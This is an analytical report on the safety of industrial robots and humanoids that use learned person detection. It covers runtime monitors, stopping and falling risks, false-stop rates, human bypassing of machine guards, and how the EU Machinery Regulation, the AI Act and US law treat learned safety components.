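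The monitor did much less well on unfamiliar kinds of image. Across six sets that included cartoons, sketches, tattoos and bad weather, the detector alone found 29.1% of people, and adding the monitor raised this to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for unfamiliar images as well, but its results contradict this. The bad-weather images are a fairer comparison for a factory, where cartoons hardly matter. On those images, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, so the monitor removed about a sixth of the misses, compared with more than half on ordinary photographs.

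This monitor would be awkward to use at the bench. At 30 images a second, a 5% false alarm rate means an average of 1.5 false alarms a second, though they would probably come in clusters. The arm would stop for these as well as for every correct rejection. Running a second large network also takes time. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest checking only some of the images, but checking every tenth image could add a third of a second to the reaction time, during which a person walks more than half a metre.

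Cross-checks use information that the network doesn't have. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that compares the objects detected by a camera network with those detected by a LiDAR network. It compares only objects inside a zone that depends on the vehicle's speed and steering, so a disagreement about something far away doesn't cause an alarm. A laboratory test on a model car showed that the idea works, but didn't establish how often it fails.

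The 2026 design by Aslam, Habib and colleagues adds more layers. Several different networks vote, and the system ignores any that disagree too much with the rest. A second monitor checks for objects unlike those in the training data. If it finds one, the vehicle switches to a non-AI program that groups laser points and fits simple shapes to them, such as cylinders for pedestrians. The system also records the data whenever a monitor raises an alarm, which developers can use to find weaknesses.

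### When the monitor is learned too

A monitor's value depends on the share of the network's misses that it catches in time to stop the arm. If the network misses a fraction p of approaches and the monitor catches a fraction c of those, the remaining miss rate is

p × (1 − c)

Suppose the network misses one approach in 1,000. A monitor that caught half the misses would reduce the rate to one in 2,000. It would have to catch 99.975% of them to reduce the rate to one in four million.

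Engineers would then have to prove that the monitor catches 99.975% of the network's misses. By the 3/n rule, they would need to collect 12,000 misses and find that the monitor caught every one. At one miss per 1,000 approaches, this would take 12 million approaches, as many as testing the network directly. They could collect misses faster by staging difficult approaches, but the result would depend on whether the staged misses resembled real ones.

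A learned monitor therefore doesn't avoid the burden of testing. It also can't serve as the simple channel of a pair, because an assessor couldn't call it perfect, and a trolley that hides a worker from YOLOv8 also hides them from DINO. Because the monitor was trained on one detector's mistakes, the developers would have to retest it whenever they changed the detector.

The monitor can still be worth having. Halving the number of misses would prevent injuries even if it earned no credit under any standard, provided the extra stops didn't lead people to switch the monitor off.

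A short conventional program can compare the network's output with the scanner's. This adds no immediate protection at the bench, since the scanner already stops the arm. But the integrator can use it to see how often the network misses people whom the scanner detects, and whether that rate changes after an update or with the seasons. This is probably the cheapest way to gather the missing evidence about the network's reliability.

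### The death at a vegetable sorting plant

Accident reports are another possible source of evidence, but they can be misleading. On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man in his forties at a bell pepper sorting and packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a robotics company and had come to check the robot's sensor. The arm seized him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

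In early press coverage, The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) reported that the machine had apparently failed to tell the man from the boxes it was handling. Asia Business Daily gave the same explanation in its headline, *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms linked to AI, includes the case with similar headlines.

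The police gave a different account in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, Kim's report for the Associated Press two days after the accident. The head of investigations at the local police station said that the robot was not an advanced one with AI, and that it simply picked up boxes and put them on pallets. Another officer, who spoke anonymously, said that its sensors were designed to identify boxes, and that security video showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the arm. The officer said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box".

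The police thought at that stage that human error was more likely than a fault in the machine, but they were still investigating possible defects. If they were right, the sensor detected a box, as its designers intended, but nothing stopped the arm from reaching for the box while a person was holding it. A sensor that recognised people might have prevented this, and so might a conventional presence sensor or a procedure that kept the arm from moving at full force during the check. It would therefore be wrong to count the death as a failure of learned perception.

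## Whether stopping makes the robot safe

At Goseong, stopping the arm after it had pressed the man against the conveyor might not have saved him, because a halted arm can keep pressing. All three ways of using the network assume that the robot becomes harmless once it receives the stop signal. That is nearly true of a fixed arm if the engineers have planned for what it carries and where it could trap someone, but it can be false for a robot that balances on two legs.

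### What a fixed arm can still do

An arm needs much more room to stop when it moves faster. The arm at the bench, moving at 500 mm/s, travels 125 mm after a stop signal. At 1,000 mm/s, with the same reaction time and deceleration, it would travel 100 mm before the brakes act and 300 mm while they slow it, for a total of 400 mm.

The delay before braking matters most for stops that begin when the arm touches someone. Suppose an arm moving at 500 mm/s touches a worker's hand that is 40 mm from a steel fixture. The arm travels 50 mm before its brakes act, so it clamps the hand against the fixture at full speed even though the stop works as designed.

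The stop may then keep the hand trapped. Robot arms commonly have spring-applied brakes that engage when the power goes off. These keep the arm from sagging, but they also hold it against whatever it has hit. Hackaday says Kenji Urada's colleagues didn't know they could cut the robot's power by opening the safety fence, but doing so might have stopped the robot without lifting the arm off him. An arm could back away a few centimetres after a collision, but it needs power to do that, and a category 0 stop removes the power. The integrator at the bench needs to give people another way to free someone, such as a control that releases the brakes so that they can push the arm away. People also need to practise using it, because an arm can drop under its own weight when its brakes are released.

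Stopping a robot can also make it drop its load. If a suction gripper loses its vacuum when the power goes off, a 5 kg motor held 1 m above the floor lands at about 4.4 m/s. A gripper held closed by springs avoids this, but its grip must also be strong enough to hold the load during braking. Slowing a 5 kg load at 10 m/s² takes 50 N, about as much as the load weighs.

Engineers can handle all of this with springs, brakes and a rescue plan, and they can test each part. Once the arm has stopped and its brakes hold, it stays still without power or software.

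### Robots that fall without power

A humanoid robot usually needs both power and active control to stay balanced. ISO uses the term "actively controlled stability" for robots that need this control and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged and four-legged robots, and robots that balance on wheels.

Cutting the power to a walking humanoid makes it fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. If a rigid pole 1.3 m tall topples from upright, its top hits the floor at about 6 m/s. A robot would partly crumple, so it might land more gently, but power and force limiting allows contact at only a fraction of a metre per second.

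The American company Agility Robotics added an external safety controller to an early version of its humanoid, Digit, but the robot fell if communication with the controller failed, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility then put a safety controller on the robot itself and added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt before cutting the power. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the onboard controller provides safety functions to PL d. Agility still judged this insufficient for people to work around the robot, and kept every Digit it had deployed behind physical barriers.

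Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) quotes Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, as saying there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots". Wise meant robots that can share a space with people without handling the same objects. Agility unveiled a robot meant to do this, Digit 5, in September 2026 (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) reports that Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling should help, because a robot that is already low has less far to fall. But the robot has to detect the person and then kneel without toppling. Before the launch, Agility had said that Digit 5 would detect people with software running on an onboard NVIDIA computer.

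### The stop in the Siemens humanoid cell

The most detailed public account of a humanoid's protective stop comes from the Siemens cell. Ding and colleagues had a Unitree G1 walk between two points on a conveyor there and move a one-inch cube. The conveyor encloses most of the 3 m by 1.5 m workspace, and the certified light curtain guards the open side.

The chain is conventional until the certified safety controller sends the stop command over the wireless link. On a fixed machine, two contactors would then cut the motor power. Ding and colleagues deliberately left contactors out, so the robot's own balancing software has to bring it to a standstill on its feet and keep it there.

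| Step | Time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the intrusion | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Settings |
| Safety controller decides to stop | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
| Wireless link carries the command | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms | Measurement; the limit is a setting |
| Robot's computer receives the command | 5–20 ms | Measurement |
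| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms | Measurement from video |

The shortest times add up to 0.37 s and the longest to 1.12 s, or nearly 1.3 s if the radio delay reaches its limit. In the 1.12 s case, the certified equipment and the radio link account for 0.1 s. The other 1.02 s depends on a computer and balancing software that nobody has certified, and the longest stop measured may not be the longest possible.

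The stopping time depends on where the robot is in its stride. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but with one foot in the air it generally has to put that foot down in a suitable place first. People spend roughly four-fifths of their walking time on one foot. If the robot's gait is similar, most stop commands will arrive while it has a foot in the air.

Braking harder stops a fixed arm sooner, but braking too hard can tip a humanoid over. Engineers have to find the quickest stop from which a humanoid can still recover its balance. The robot can also walk towards a person while it is stopping, so Ding and colleagues restrict its route and speed.

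To test what happens when communication fails, they switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its wired connection and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 s, without falling. This is a clear improvement on the early Digit, but 12 successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a robot that falls in as many as 22% of such stops. At four approaches an hour, PL d would allow a fall in only one in four million.

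Ding and colleagues had also planned 20 to 30 trials each of several other situations, including people crossing the curtain while the robot was walking, picking up the cube or putting it down. They leave the reliability results and a count of false stops to a later study. They don't claim a performance level for the complete system, because the robot's part of the chain has no established failure rate. They tentatively compare the stop to category 1, but a robot that stays powered while it stands seems closer to category 2.

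Until someone can certify the balancing software, they recommend limiting how often the robot has to stop, keeping it to walking speeds from which it can recover, and providing physical protection against a fall. The simplest protection would be a barrier as far from the robot as the robot is tall, but this would take up much of the floor space that a humanoid is supposed to save.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

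Ding and colleagues describe the G1's balancing software as proprietary and don't say whether it is learned. In a related project, also using the G1, the stop itself is learned. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained one control policy to do the work and a fallback policy to bring the robot to a stable standing pose when a stop is triggered. They then trained a third network to predict whether the fallback policy would succeed.

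This third network is a monitor of the robot's own condition. It estimates, for the robot's current state x, the probability

V(x) = P(the robot reaches the standing pose in time, without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overextended joint, if the stop begins in state x)

If the estimate falls too low, the monitor can trigger a stop before the robot reaches a position where it can no longer stop safely.

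Testing stops on a real robot would mean letting it fall repeatedly, so Sun and colleagues used a simulator. They recorded the G1 as it picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it away and put it down. They then loaded moments from these recordings into the simulator, triggered the fallback policy at each one and noted whether the simulated robot ended up standing. After training the monitor on a first batch, they sampled more densely the parts of the movement where it made its worst mistakes. With about 7,300 simulated stops, the monitor recognised 87.9% of the states from which a stop would fail. Sampling the movement evenly took about 12,600 stops to reach 89.2%.

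In about 35% of the moments that Sun and colleagues sampled evenly from recordings of the real robot's runs, the simulated stop ended in a fall or a collision. Stopping was risky while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, but mostly safe during ordinary walking. When the stop failed in their simulated tests, the robot's legs typically stood still while its upper body hit something, because the fallback policy had learned to stand up straight without accounting for what was nearby. Someone who pressed the emergency stop at a random moment would therefore have had roughly a one in three chance of causing another accident, though perhaps only a bump against the conveyor.

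The monitor can be more or less cautious, depending on where its threshold lies.

| Test | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, most cautious setting | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Simulation, middle setting | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Simulation, least cautious setting | 81.5% | 98.9% |
| Real robot, five new runs | 94.1% | 70.0% |

If the five new runs had the same mix of safe and unsafe moments as the earlier ones, the monitor would have raised an alarm more than half of the time, and a stop would still have failed in about 4% of the moments without an alarm. When the simulated floor had more grip than usual, an abrupt stop could tip the robot over the edge of its feet, and the share of unsafe states the monitor detected fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. A new rubber mat in a factory could have a similar effect.

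Sun and colleagues say that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states meets the requirements of SIL 2. The figure matches one definition of SIL 2, a probability of failure on demand between 0.001 and 0.01, but that definition applies to systems that rarely have to act. The 99% also comes from simulation, and counts individual states instead of complete stops. Ding and colleagues have a more cautious and better-supported position: they expect such a monitor to reduce the remaining risk, but not to provide a certifiable failure rate by itself. Three Siemens engineers, Caiwu Ding, Tao Cui and Lingyun Wang, worked on both papers.

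Even an accurate monitor couldn't fully solve the problem. If a person steps through the light curtain while the robot is leaning over the conveyor, the monitor may correctly predict that stopping will fail. The robot then has to risk a bad stop or keep moving near the person. Designers would do better to use the monitor's predictions in advance to change the task or the fallback policy so that the robot spends less time in such positions. Sun and colleagues suggest improving the fallback policy this way and adding a recovery movement that brings the robot back to a position from which it can stop.

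If a learned policy carries out the stop on these robots, engineers can't keep all learned software outside the safety function. They can still keep learned perception outside it, as Siemens did with its light curtain. Otherwise they need a fence, or a posture that the robot can reach reliably and hold without power.

### A standard in draft

No published ISO standard covers the balancing robot's stop. According to BSI, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of a robot that moves around; ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots with actively controlled stability; and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't apply in industry. A study group at the engineering association IEEE (2025) called stability the "critical bottleneck", the area that most urgently needs performance measures and safety tests.

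ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, so ISO's committee members were still commenting on the text and it could change substantially. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. The German standards body DIN lists a European version, in preparation since January 2026.

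The draft covers legged and wheeled balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public. Like the first part of ISO 10218, it covers the robot and not the finished application, for which ISO will develop a separate second part. Until both parts exist, a company that installs a humanoid has to make its own case that the robot can stop without hurting anybody.

### How false stops add up

If stopping can cause harm, unnecessary stops matter for safety as well as for output. When either the network or the scanner can stop the arm, their false stops add up:

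false stops per hour ≈ network's false stops per hour + scanner's false stops per hour

The sum is slightly too high if both sometimes stop for the same harmless object.

A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If the network wrongly detects a person in one image out of 10,000, and a single detection is enough to stop the arm, it causes 10.8 false stops an hour. If each stop interrupts work for 30 seconds, the bench loses 9% of its working time. Four cameras with the same error rate would cause about 43 false stops an hour, unless their errors tended to coincide.

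The usual remedy is to wait until several images give the same result. The table compares three rules, assuming that errors in different images are independent and that the network detects a half-hidden worker in only half of the images.

| Images needed for a stop | False stops | Average wait to detect the half-hidden worker | Distance walked in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 10.8 an hour | 2 images (0.07 s) | 0.11 m |
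| Two of the last three | One in 460 hours | 4.7 images (0.16 s) | 0.25 m |
| Three in a row | One in 9 million hours | 14 images (0.47 s) | 0.75 m |

Waiting for three detections in a row adds only 67 ms when the network detects the worker in every image, but much more for the half-hidden worker, because every missed image restarts the count. This rule gives the least protection to the people who are hardest to detect. Requiring detections in only two of the last three images seems a better compromise.

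The very low rates in the second column are unrealistic because false detections often persist from one image to the next. A coat on a hook may look like a person in hundreds of images in a row. If one false alarm in ten has a lasting cause like this, about one false stop an hour will remain under any of the three rules. The integrator has to remove those causes one at a time, for instance by moving the coat hook or retraining the network.

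The response could also be gradual, with a first detection slowing the arm and a second stopping it. A false alarm would then usually slow the arm briefly instead of stopping it, and if a person really was there, the arm would already need less distance to stop.

A balancing robot risks falling every time it makes a false stop. If one stop in 1,000 ended in a fall, a robot with 10.8 false stops an hour would fall about every 93 hours. On a fixed arm, the stops that the network adds normally only waste time, but on a humanoid they could injure someone who was never in danger from the robot's ordinary work. An extra channel is worth having on a humanoid only if it prevents more harm to people who would otherwise go undetected than it causes through falls.

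### Why people defeat safeguards

People can also respond to unwanted stops by disabling the protection. Germany's accident insurers have studied how often this happens with machines in general. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) collected general estimates from 940 people, most of them inspectors or safety officers, and detailed reports on 202 cases in metalworking firms. On average, the 940 respondents estimated that people had bypassed about 37% of protective devices, temporarily or permanently.

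In the full German report, which DGUV hosts, 43% of the reasons respondents gave for defeating safeguards were faster work, time pressure or higher output. In the detailed cases, the safeguard often blocked the operator's view of the work, and interruptions were a somewhat smaller problem. When people had defeated a safeguard to set up a machine or run it automatically, 30% to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do the job with the safeguard working.

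The operators also thought they were in little danger. They rated the added risk at 2.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 6, while inspectors and safety officers rated it at 4.2. Accidents had happened on 27 of the machines, or about one in eight, though the defeated safeguard had not necessarily caused them. A safeguard defeated for a special task usually stayed defeated when the machine went back to automatic operation.

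The insurers repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022 with 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (February 2024) reports the respondents' estimate that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. More than half believed the problem had declined over the previous ten years. But the estimate for wood and metal companies, the closest match to the earlier study, was 39.6%, so there is no clear sign of improvement in that sector. Both surveys rely on estimates, and the newer one recruited people partly through trade fairs and social media, which may have attracted those who already saw a problem.

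Management makes a large difference. Half of the respondents in the newer survey knew of a case in which a manager knew about a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and 36.8% of respondents reported a resulting accident, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French report on the same survey, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to defeated safeguards.

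The results are better for the kind of sensor that guards the bench. In the newer survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people often or permanently defeat movable guards, such as doors with interlocks. Only 14.9% said the same of devices that get in the way less, such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats. The 2006 study also found that people rarely defeat laser scanners and light curtains. But that record comes mostly from machines that people don't have to approach all the time. Workers would probably like a scanner much less if it stopped the arm whenever they reached for a motor.

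Neither survey measured how many false stops people will tolerate, so integrators have no figure to design to. Respondents in the newer survey most often said safeguards were defeated while clearing faults (63.3%), setting up (52.1%) and making repairs (51.1%). A safe slow mode for these jobs would remove much of the temptation. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory also singled out poor machine design when it investigated computer-controlled machine tools, according to *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* (2013). The integrator could also log every stop with its cause and treat a rise in false stops as a safety problem before workers start bypassing the safeguard.

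In the newer survey, 72.4% of respondents chose intelligent safeguards, including cameras that can tell people from machinery, as a way to prevent defeating, more than chose any other answer. This is the opinion of safety professionals, not a test result, but it supports the engineers who want learned perception to do more. However, a camera could make the scanner's false stops rarer only by replacing or overriding the scanner, which would make learned perception part of the safety function.

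## Whether the law accepts a learned safety component

European law doesn't forbid an integrator from replacing the scanner with a learned safety component, but it may require an independent body to assess that component. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006.

### Who has to check the machine

Under the Regulation, a manufacturer is anyone who builds a machine to sell or to use. At the bench, the manufacturer is normally the integrator, or the company itself if it assembles the cell. For most machinery, manufacturers assess their own work, sign a declaration and attach the CE marking.

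Annex I lists the exceptions in two parts. Products in Part A must always be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do so. Products in Part B do not need a notified body if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. Harmonised standards are European standards that the European Commission has listed as a way of complying with a law.

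| Entry in Annex I | What it covers | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Part A, item 5 | Separately sold safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions | A notified body |
| Part A, item 6 | Systems of the same kind built into a machine and not sold separately | A notified body, for that system only |
| Part B, item 15 | Protective devices that detect people | The manufacturer if harmonised standards cover everything, otherwise a notified body |
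| Part B, item 17 | Logic units for safety functions, such as a safety relay | The same as for item 15 |
| No entry | An industrial robot cell as a whole | The manufacturer |

The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) confirm that, under item 6, the notified body assesses only the embedded learning system. The integrator would still assess the rest of the bench.

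Some requirements apply whoever does the assessment. Once a stop command has been given, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. This seems to rule out letting the network cancel a scanner stop when the network sees only a trolley. An integrator could argue that no stop command exists until the network agrees with the scanner, but the network would then be part of the safety function. The Regulation also requires emergency stops to back up other safeguards, not replace them.

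The rules on stopping fit a balancing robot less well. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy supply to its motors, which could make a humanoid fall. A separate provision allows a stop that leaves the power on "for operational reasons", if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. A humanoid's manufacturer would probably have to rely on that provision and show that the robot is stable enough not to fall.

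### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

The network at the bench learns during development and then stays fixed. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether items 5 and 6 cover such a network.

On the narrow reading, the two items cover only systems that keep changing in use. Metalltechnische Industrie's *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung* (2026), a presentation from the Austrian metal industry's association, says that fully trained AI falls outside both items. It cites recital 55, part of the Regulation's preamble, which can guide interpretation but doesn't create obligations.

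The binding text offers some support. Manufacturers must assess any hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour that they can foresee when it goes on the market. They must also prevent dangerous changes to the machine's settings or rules, including during its "learning phase". Both provisions make most sense for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory.

The Regulation also combines two conditions, machine learning and self-evolving behaviour, which *Control systems in the new regulation* (Boy and Juncker, 2024) treats as separate properties. If every trained network were self-evolving, the second condition would add nothing to the first.

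On the broad reading, a network that evolved during training counts even if it no longer changes. The certification company Intertek (2025) takes this view and includes pre-trained neural networks and systems that have finished reinforcement learning. It argues that learned behaviour is risky because it is hard to predict, whenever the learning took place. Intertek also cites the network's ability to respond to new patterns, but this is a weak test because a laser scanner also responds to people it has not detected before. Intertek would gain business if more products needed certification, though the Austrian association's members would save money if fewer did.

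The purpose of Part A is a better argument for the broad reading. The Commission may place a product there if it poses a serious potential risk and harmonised standards are lacking, or if existing methods for assessing a new technology's risk are uncertain. A frozen network used to protect people fits that description well. The narrow reading would also leave items 5 and 6 with very little to cover, because TR 5469 already advises that AI in or near a safety function should not keep learning during use.

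The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, avoids this problem because its definition says only that an AI system "may" adapt after deployment. Mücke and Hubert (2025) apply the definition to YOLO, the family of detectors that includes YOLOv8, and find that a version trained once offline doesn't adapt. It can still qualify as an AI system because of the word "may". Lawmakers could have used similar wording for machinery but didn't, which slightly favours the narrow reading.

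The European Commission hasn't settled whether the law accepts a learned safety component. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article last updated on 11 November 2026, reports that the Commission's expert group had approved four chapters of its official guide, none of which deals with AI safety functions. The guide's editorial group had not fully approved the draft on that subject. The complete guide was due by the end of 2026.

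Even a clear answer in the guide wouldn't bind a court. The European Commission's draft minutes, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), describe the guide as purely supportive. In a separate discussion about seat belts, member states warned that courts would ultimately follow the legal text.

The narrow reading is closer to the law's wording, but the broad one fits its purpose better, so an integrator who relies on the narrow reading may have to get the network assessed after the bench is in use.

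### The two readings at the bench

The dispute affects the three layouts very differently.

| Role of the network | If frozen networks count as self-evolving | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Helps schedule tasks | No notified body | No notified body |
| Only adds stops, and the safety case doesn't rely on them | Probably no notified body, but open to argument | No notified body if the integrator builds it in |
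| Is the safety function, built in by the integrator | Notified body assesses the network | Integrator may assess it |
| Is the safety function, bought as a separate person detector | Notified body assesses the detector | Notified body probably still needed, under Part B |

Engineers who keep the network outside the safety function can largely ignore the dispute. The scanner and safety relay fall under Part B, but their manufacturers meet its requirements before selling them. Certificates that notified bodies issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire, although the certified products must also meet any applicable new requirements.

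The legal status of a network that only adds stops depends on what counts as a safety function. The Regulation's test, much like ISO 13850's, is whether a failure could increase the risk. If the extra stops fail, the scanner still protects the worker, and the integrator has already judged that protection sufficient. Under a DGUV principle, AI assistance systems can support people but can't count as a safety function, which supports not treating such a network as one. The argument fails if the integrator relies on the cameras to protect somebody who leans over the scanner's beam, because the network then reduces a risk that the scanner doesn't cover.

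When a network is itself the safety function, the narrow reading oddly makes assessment stricter for a specialist company than for an integrator who may have much less experience of testing such networks. The company, if it sold a learned person detector, would be selling a protective device under Part B. It could avoid a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover everything relevant, and the current standards for protective devices don't cover learned recognition of people. An integrator who trained a similar network and built it into the bench wouldn't be selling a separate safety component. Since robot cells aren't in Annex I, the integrator could assess the network without a notified body.

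Engineers who count the network and scanner together are also relying on the network for safety, so on the broad reading they need a notified body to assess it. The Regulation doesn't specify how to combine the two channels' probabilities, but it does require that errors in the control system's logic don't lead to hazardous situations. That requirement would be hard to meet using only a network that misses one approach in 1,000. It is easier to meet if the scanner stops the arm when the network misses someone.

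Retraining adds more work. Manufacturers must enable a log of each version of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on the market, and keep it for five years. A new version every three months would add 20 versions to the log in that time. Control systems that are self-evolving and operate with varying autonomy must also record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. A notified body's certificate lasts at most five years, and the body would probably need to examine a retrained network before the certificate could cover it.

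IBF Solutions reports that four industry associations wanted to postpone items 5 and 6 and the related requirements for control systems, partly because standards weren't ready. The European Union's 2026 changes to the Regulation did not change the items or the starting date.

### The AI Act's new route into machinery law

Those changes were part of a wider amendment to the AI Act, which sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. The original Act would have applied these requirements directly to AI safety components in machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation. Negotiators agreed in May 2026 to change this. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council of member states followed on 29 June.

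*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July and moves machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the EU's AI Act. For products in Section B, the Act still determines which AI systems are high-risk, but most of its requirements no longer apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can block. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

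The Commission's new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They must also reflect its provisions on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until harmonised standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

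The amendment also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products to 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will therefore get its AI requirements no later than other products. For the 18 months between January 2027 and August 2028, the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements apply without the added AI requirements.

The amendment also changes the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The preamble excludes systems intended only for purposes such as performance optimisation or user assistance, so a network that only schedules tasks at the bench should not qualify. A network that adds stops to protect people seems to meet the definition, even if the integrator does not rely on it for the required risk reduction.

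Under the AI Act, the network is high-risk only if the product also requires third-party assessment, so the dispute over "self-evolving" matters here too. If the integrator can assess a frozen, built-in network without a notified body, the network probably isn't high-risk and the 2028 requirements won't apply to it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) offer a general method for all the product laws in Annex I and allow for more detailed guidance on each sector.

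Machine builders wanted machinery law to handle AI so they could avoid complying with two overlapping sets of rules. The German machine builders' association, VDMA, supported the move to Section B to reduce bureaucracy. But during the negotiations it warned that complicated additions were undermining the benefit, and said it would rather keep the original rules than accept a halfway solution. The final text could still prove to be a halfway solution, since the Commission has to put much of what the AI Act required back into machinery law.

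Trade unions objected to taking machinery out of the directly applicable rules, and the adopted text gives workers some reason for concern. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace. It no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and it isn't among the articles that the Commission must carry over. Separate European law still obliges employers to consult workers about the safety effects of new technology, so workers would keep some say. But that duty isn't specific to AI, and the machine's manufacturer can't fulfil it for the employer.

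### A technical specification in progress

The notified body and the integrator would need agreed methods for judging the network. ISO and IEC are developing a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to succeed the guidance in TR 5469. Part 1 is to contain requirements, part 2 guidance and part 3 examples.

Comments on a committee draft of part 3 closed in April 2026, so an integrator shouldn't base a design on its details yet.

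Publishing the international technical specification would give assessors a common set of requirements. But it would not be a European harmonised standard, so following it wouldn't by itself allow a manufacturer to presume that the network complies with the Machinery Regulation. Existing standards may not help much either. The Commission's expert group heard in April that about 670 machinery standards were under review, and that the Commission would add restrictions where the standards don't cover new requirements such as those on AI.

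### The United States

American law has no equivalent of items 5 and 6. A manufacturer can sell an industrial robot with a learned safety sensor without getting a government-authorised body to approve the sensor, and nobody has to decide whether the network is self-evolving.

The main duties fall on the employer. Under the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA has no standard specifically for industrial robots, but its general machine-guarding rule applies to them. That rule requires employers to protect people from moving parts and gives "electronic safety devices" as an example. It sets no performance level and doesn't mention how a device should recognise a person.

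The detailed requirements are in consensus standards such as R15.06-2025, the American edition of ISO 10218. It is voluntary, but OSHA can use such standards as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it. If an arm injured the worker at the bench, investigators would probably ask whether the protective stop met the standard's default of PL d and, if not, whether the integrator had justified a lower grade. The worker might also sue the maker of the robot or sensor, and the standard could then be evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done.

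In practice this favours a conventional stop that meets the standard without the network. An employer can add the network to such a stop with little legal difficulty, as long as the network can't block the scanner. The employer or integrator can also count the two channels together, but would have to defend the calculation without a notified body's approval. Replacing the scanner with a network is the hardest choice to defend. No regulator has to approve the network in advance, so its first independent assessment might come after somebody has been hurt.
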